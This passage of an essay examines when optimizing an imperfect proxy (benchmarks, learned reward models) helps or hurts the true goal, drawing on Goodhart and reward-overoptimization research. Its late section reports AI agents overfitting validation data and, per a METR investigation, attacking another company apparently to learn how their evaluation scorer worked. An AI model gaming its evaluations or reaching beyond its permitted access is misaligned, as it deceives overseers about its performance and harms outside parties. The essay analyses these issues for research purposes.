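where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. The rate is negative only if $c$ is below $-a$, and in that case the measure and the goal were negatively correlated from the start. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, for example, the rate is −0.25, so every bit of selection does harm. Normal distributions can describe a measure that always helps or one that always hurts, but not one that helps at first and hurts later.

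In the helpful case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign", the correlation between measure and goal approaches zero among the very highest scores, so the measure becomes nearly useless for ranking the top candidates. But their average quality keeps rising as the required score goes up.

### Rare, enormous errors

A reversal can happen when errors are usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose models' true quality on a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2 points. One model in 1,000 has memorized leaked test answers, which adds 10 points to its score, and this is equally common among good and bad models. Scores are otherwise exact. The table shows what happens as we select only models with scores further above the average.

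| Minimum score above average | Share of selected models with leaked answers | Average true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6% | 3.0 points |
| 4 points | 4% | 4.5 points |
| 6 points | 42% | 3.9 points |
| 8 points | 96% | 0.9 points |

Up to a point, stricter selection yields better models. Beyond that point, a high score is more likely to come from a leak than from quality, so the average quality of the selected models falls. In this example, average quality would recover at still higher scores, because a leak can add only 10 points.

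If the error is truly heavy-tailed, quality never recovers. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, quality returns to the unselected average as the required score goes to infinity. In the limit, selection does no better or worse than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, quality instead grows without bound.

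The thickness of the error's tail can matter more than the overall correlation between measure and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the error has a power-law tail, a common type of heavy tail, and that tail is thicker than the goal's. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

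If large errors tend to occur where quality is low, selecting on the score can give worse results than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which quality averages 1 before selection. In one version, when the required score $m$ is large, the average quality of the selected candidates falls to about $1/m^2$, or roughly 0.01 at a score of 10. Raising the required score further drives average quality towards zero, its lowest possible value.

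By contrast, when a model is chosen in advance, the probability of a sampling error on a benchmark falls faster than exponentially with the error's size. So the theory of tails would have predicted no reversal on ImageNet as long as researchers didn't search out the rare errors, as the coin-toss attack does. The replications show that researchers didn't do this, but they provide no evidence about proxies whose errors have heavy tails.

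### A learned reward that stopped working

Developers often improve a language model with a learned proxy for human judgment. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then optimize the language model to score highly on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this optimization can go.

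Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

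With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from the model's original ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

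The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the score peaked at the best of 100 answers, it would not fall back to the level of an unselected answer until about the best of five million. So by the formula, moderate overoptimization is worse than stopping at the peak but better than not optimizing at all.

Gao and colleagues note that the regressional model can't explain a fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, because optimization finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stopped helping.

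Heavy tails are another possible explanation, and Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 ordinary chatbot answers looked roughly normal. Random text gave less clear results for one model, but overall the results were consistent with light tails. Independent light-tailed errors would not cause a reversal, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse. However, they did not test the same reward models as Gao and colleagues, and they could not search every possible text for extreme scores.

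### Was there simply less pressure on ImageNet?

By one measure, the reward models were under no more optimization pressure than ImageNet, so weak optimization may not explain why ImageNet avoided a reversal. The measure is the number of bits needed to specify a choice. ImageNet's validation set can reliably score up to 257,397 models chosen in advance, and picking one of them takes at most 18 bits. Picking one of 60,000 answers with a reward model takes about 16. The KL formula gives slightly lower figures of 16.5 bits for the models and 14.4 bits (or 10 nats, the unit Gao and colleagues use) for the answers.

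The comparison is imperfect because the 257,397 models are a statistical limit, not a count of what researchers tried. Researchers also built on earlier winners, so selection accumulated. Choosing the best of ten models 20 times in a row, each time starting from the last winner, amounts to 66 bits of selection. Nobody knows the total for ImageNet, but the estimated description lengths for ResNet-152, about 430 to 1,030 bits, give a rough idea of how high it could be.

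Bits also don't measure what kind of answer or model gets selected. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ for similar effects. A model can change a lot without affecting the proxy score or the true score, or change slightly in a way that exploits the proxy. A search through 60,000 free-form answers can find text unlike anything the reward model has learned to score, whereas a search through 257,397 image classifiers mostly finds classifiers that make similar mistakes, and the correct labels stay correct whichever classifier is tested.

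With heavy-tailed errors, we could infer almost nothing from the amount of KL. Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL. Suppose a model's answers have a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Raising that probability to $5/t$ adds at least 5 points to the average reward. This takes about 0.07 nats of KL for $t=1{,}000$, and only about 0.00014 for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The model's true quality hardly improves, because nearly all of its answers are the same as before.

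This suggests that ImageNet and the reward models differ more in the proxies' errors than in the amount of optimization pressure, but nobody has tested this by applying the same search to both kinds of proxy.

### Newer results on learned rewards

Later work confirms that reversals are common with learned rewards but shows that they aren't inevitable. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimization gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

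A proxy's imperfection doesn't by itself determine which of these happens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it can't do systematic harm. Likewise, a benchmark that overstated every model's performance equally would be harmless for choosing between them.

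More data postpones the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score it reached. In theory, the best achievable gain is of order

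$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL. Optimizing beyond roughly $\log M$ can't bring much more and risks a fall. In the simplest form of the formula, 500 times as many comparisons, the full range of the experiment, raise the limit by only about 40%.

The formula fitted the measured peaks well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, however, it fitted barely better than a plain logarithm (0.992 against 0.990). The proof also assumes that the proxy correctly estimates each answer's expected quality from the available data. With such a proxy, predicted gains are real on average, so the true reward levels off instead of falling. Trained reward models don't meet this assumption, and optimizing against them can lower the true reward.

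Changing the selection rule can also help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that results from standard best-of-$n$ sampling showed the usual rise and fall as the number of answers grew. Results kept improving with a more pessimistic rule, which guards against answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This supports the view that such answers cause much of the fall.

The most extreme recent case involved very little measured optimization pressure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL at step 45 was about 0.007 nats. This may be a per-token figure, which training software often reports, and the KL for a whole answer would then be much larger. With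 84 questions, the fall in accuracy could also be partly chance, but a larger test after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. Of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

### Restrained researchers and unrestrained agents

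A common reply to the benchmark evidence is that most researchers wanted a model that worked, so they didn't look for quirks of the test set. An AI agent told to raise a score might look for them.

Restraint can't be the main protection, however. Kaggle contestants tuned to the public score for money and prestige, and usually inflated it only slightly. The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied didn't visibly overfit when they saw only scores, but often did when they had the validation data and orders to maximize the score. The experiment changed both their instructions and their access, and didn't separate the two effects. Even so, an agent that sees only a score can use only the little information it contains, whatever the agent's motives.

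The reply is more convincing about access, because a capable agent may try to get more of it. In 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported on an incident at OpenAI in which agents attacked another company. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer of the agents' evaluation worked. In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their own results because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. The benchmark finding is similarly limited to agents that can't read or change the test, and it isn't evidence that agents won't try to do so.

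### How much should this change your mind?

ImageNet accuracy remained a good guide to population accuracy after years of competition, so the claim that every measure fails once people aim at it is false. How much to revise belief in a weaker version of the claim depends on how surprising this result would be if that version were true. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

The results from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST, SQuAD and Kaggle are strong evidence against the claim that repeatedly choosing models by their score on a large held-out test set usually makes population accuracy worse. They are perhaps 20 times less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so someone who gave it a 50% probability before seeing them should now give it about 5%.

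The broader claim is that optimizing an imperfect proxy hard usually makes the goal worse. Even if this is true, test-set reuse could easily be an exception, since sampling error has light tails and scores reveal little about the test set. Suppose the chance of finding so little overfitting was 60% if the broader claim is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should then lower that only to 40%. The finding should change almost nothing about what we expect from learned reward models, because experiments on them have directly shown the goal improving at first and then getting worse as optimization continues.

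The finding does make those reversals easier to manage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that under certain conditions the true reward has a single peak, which makes the best stopping point practical to find. A developer can look for it by repeatedly checking the model on held-out examples with trustworthy labels. The benchmark studies suggest that a reasonably large set of such examples can stay reliable through many checks, provided that the system being optimized receives only the score.
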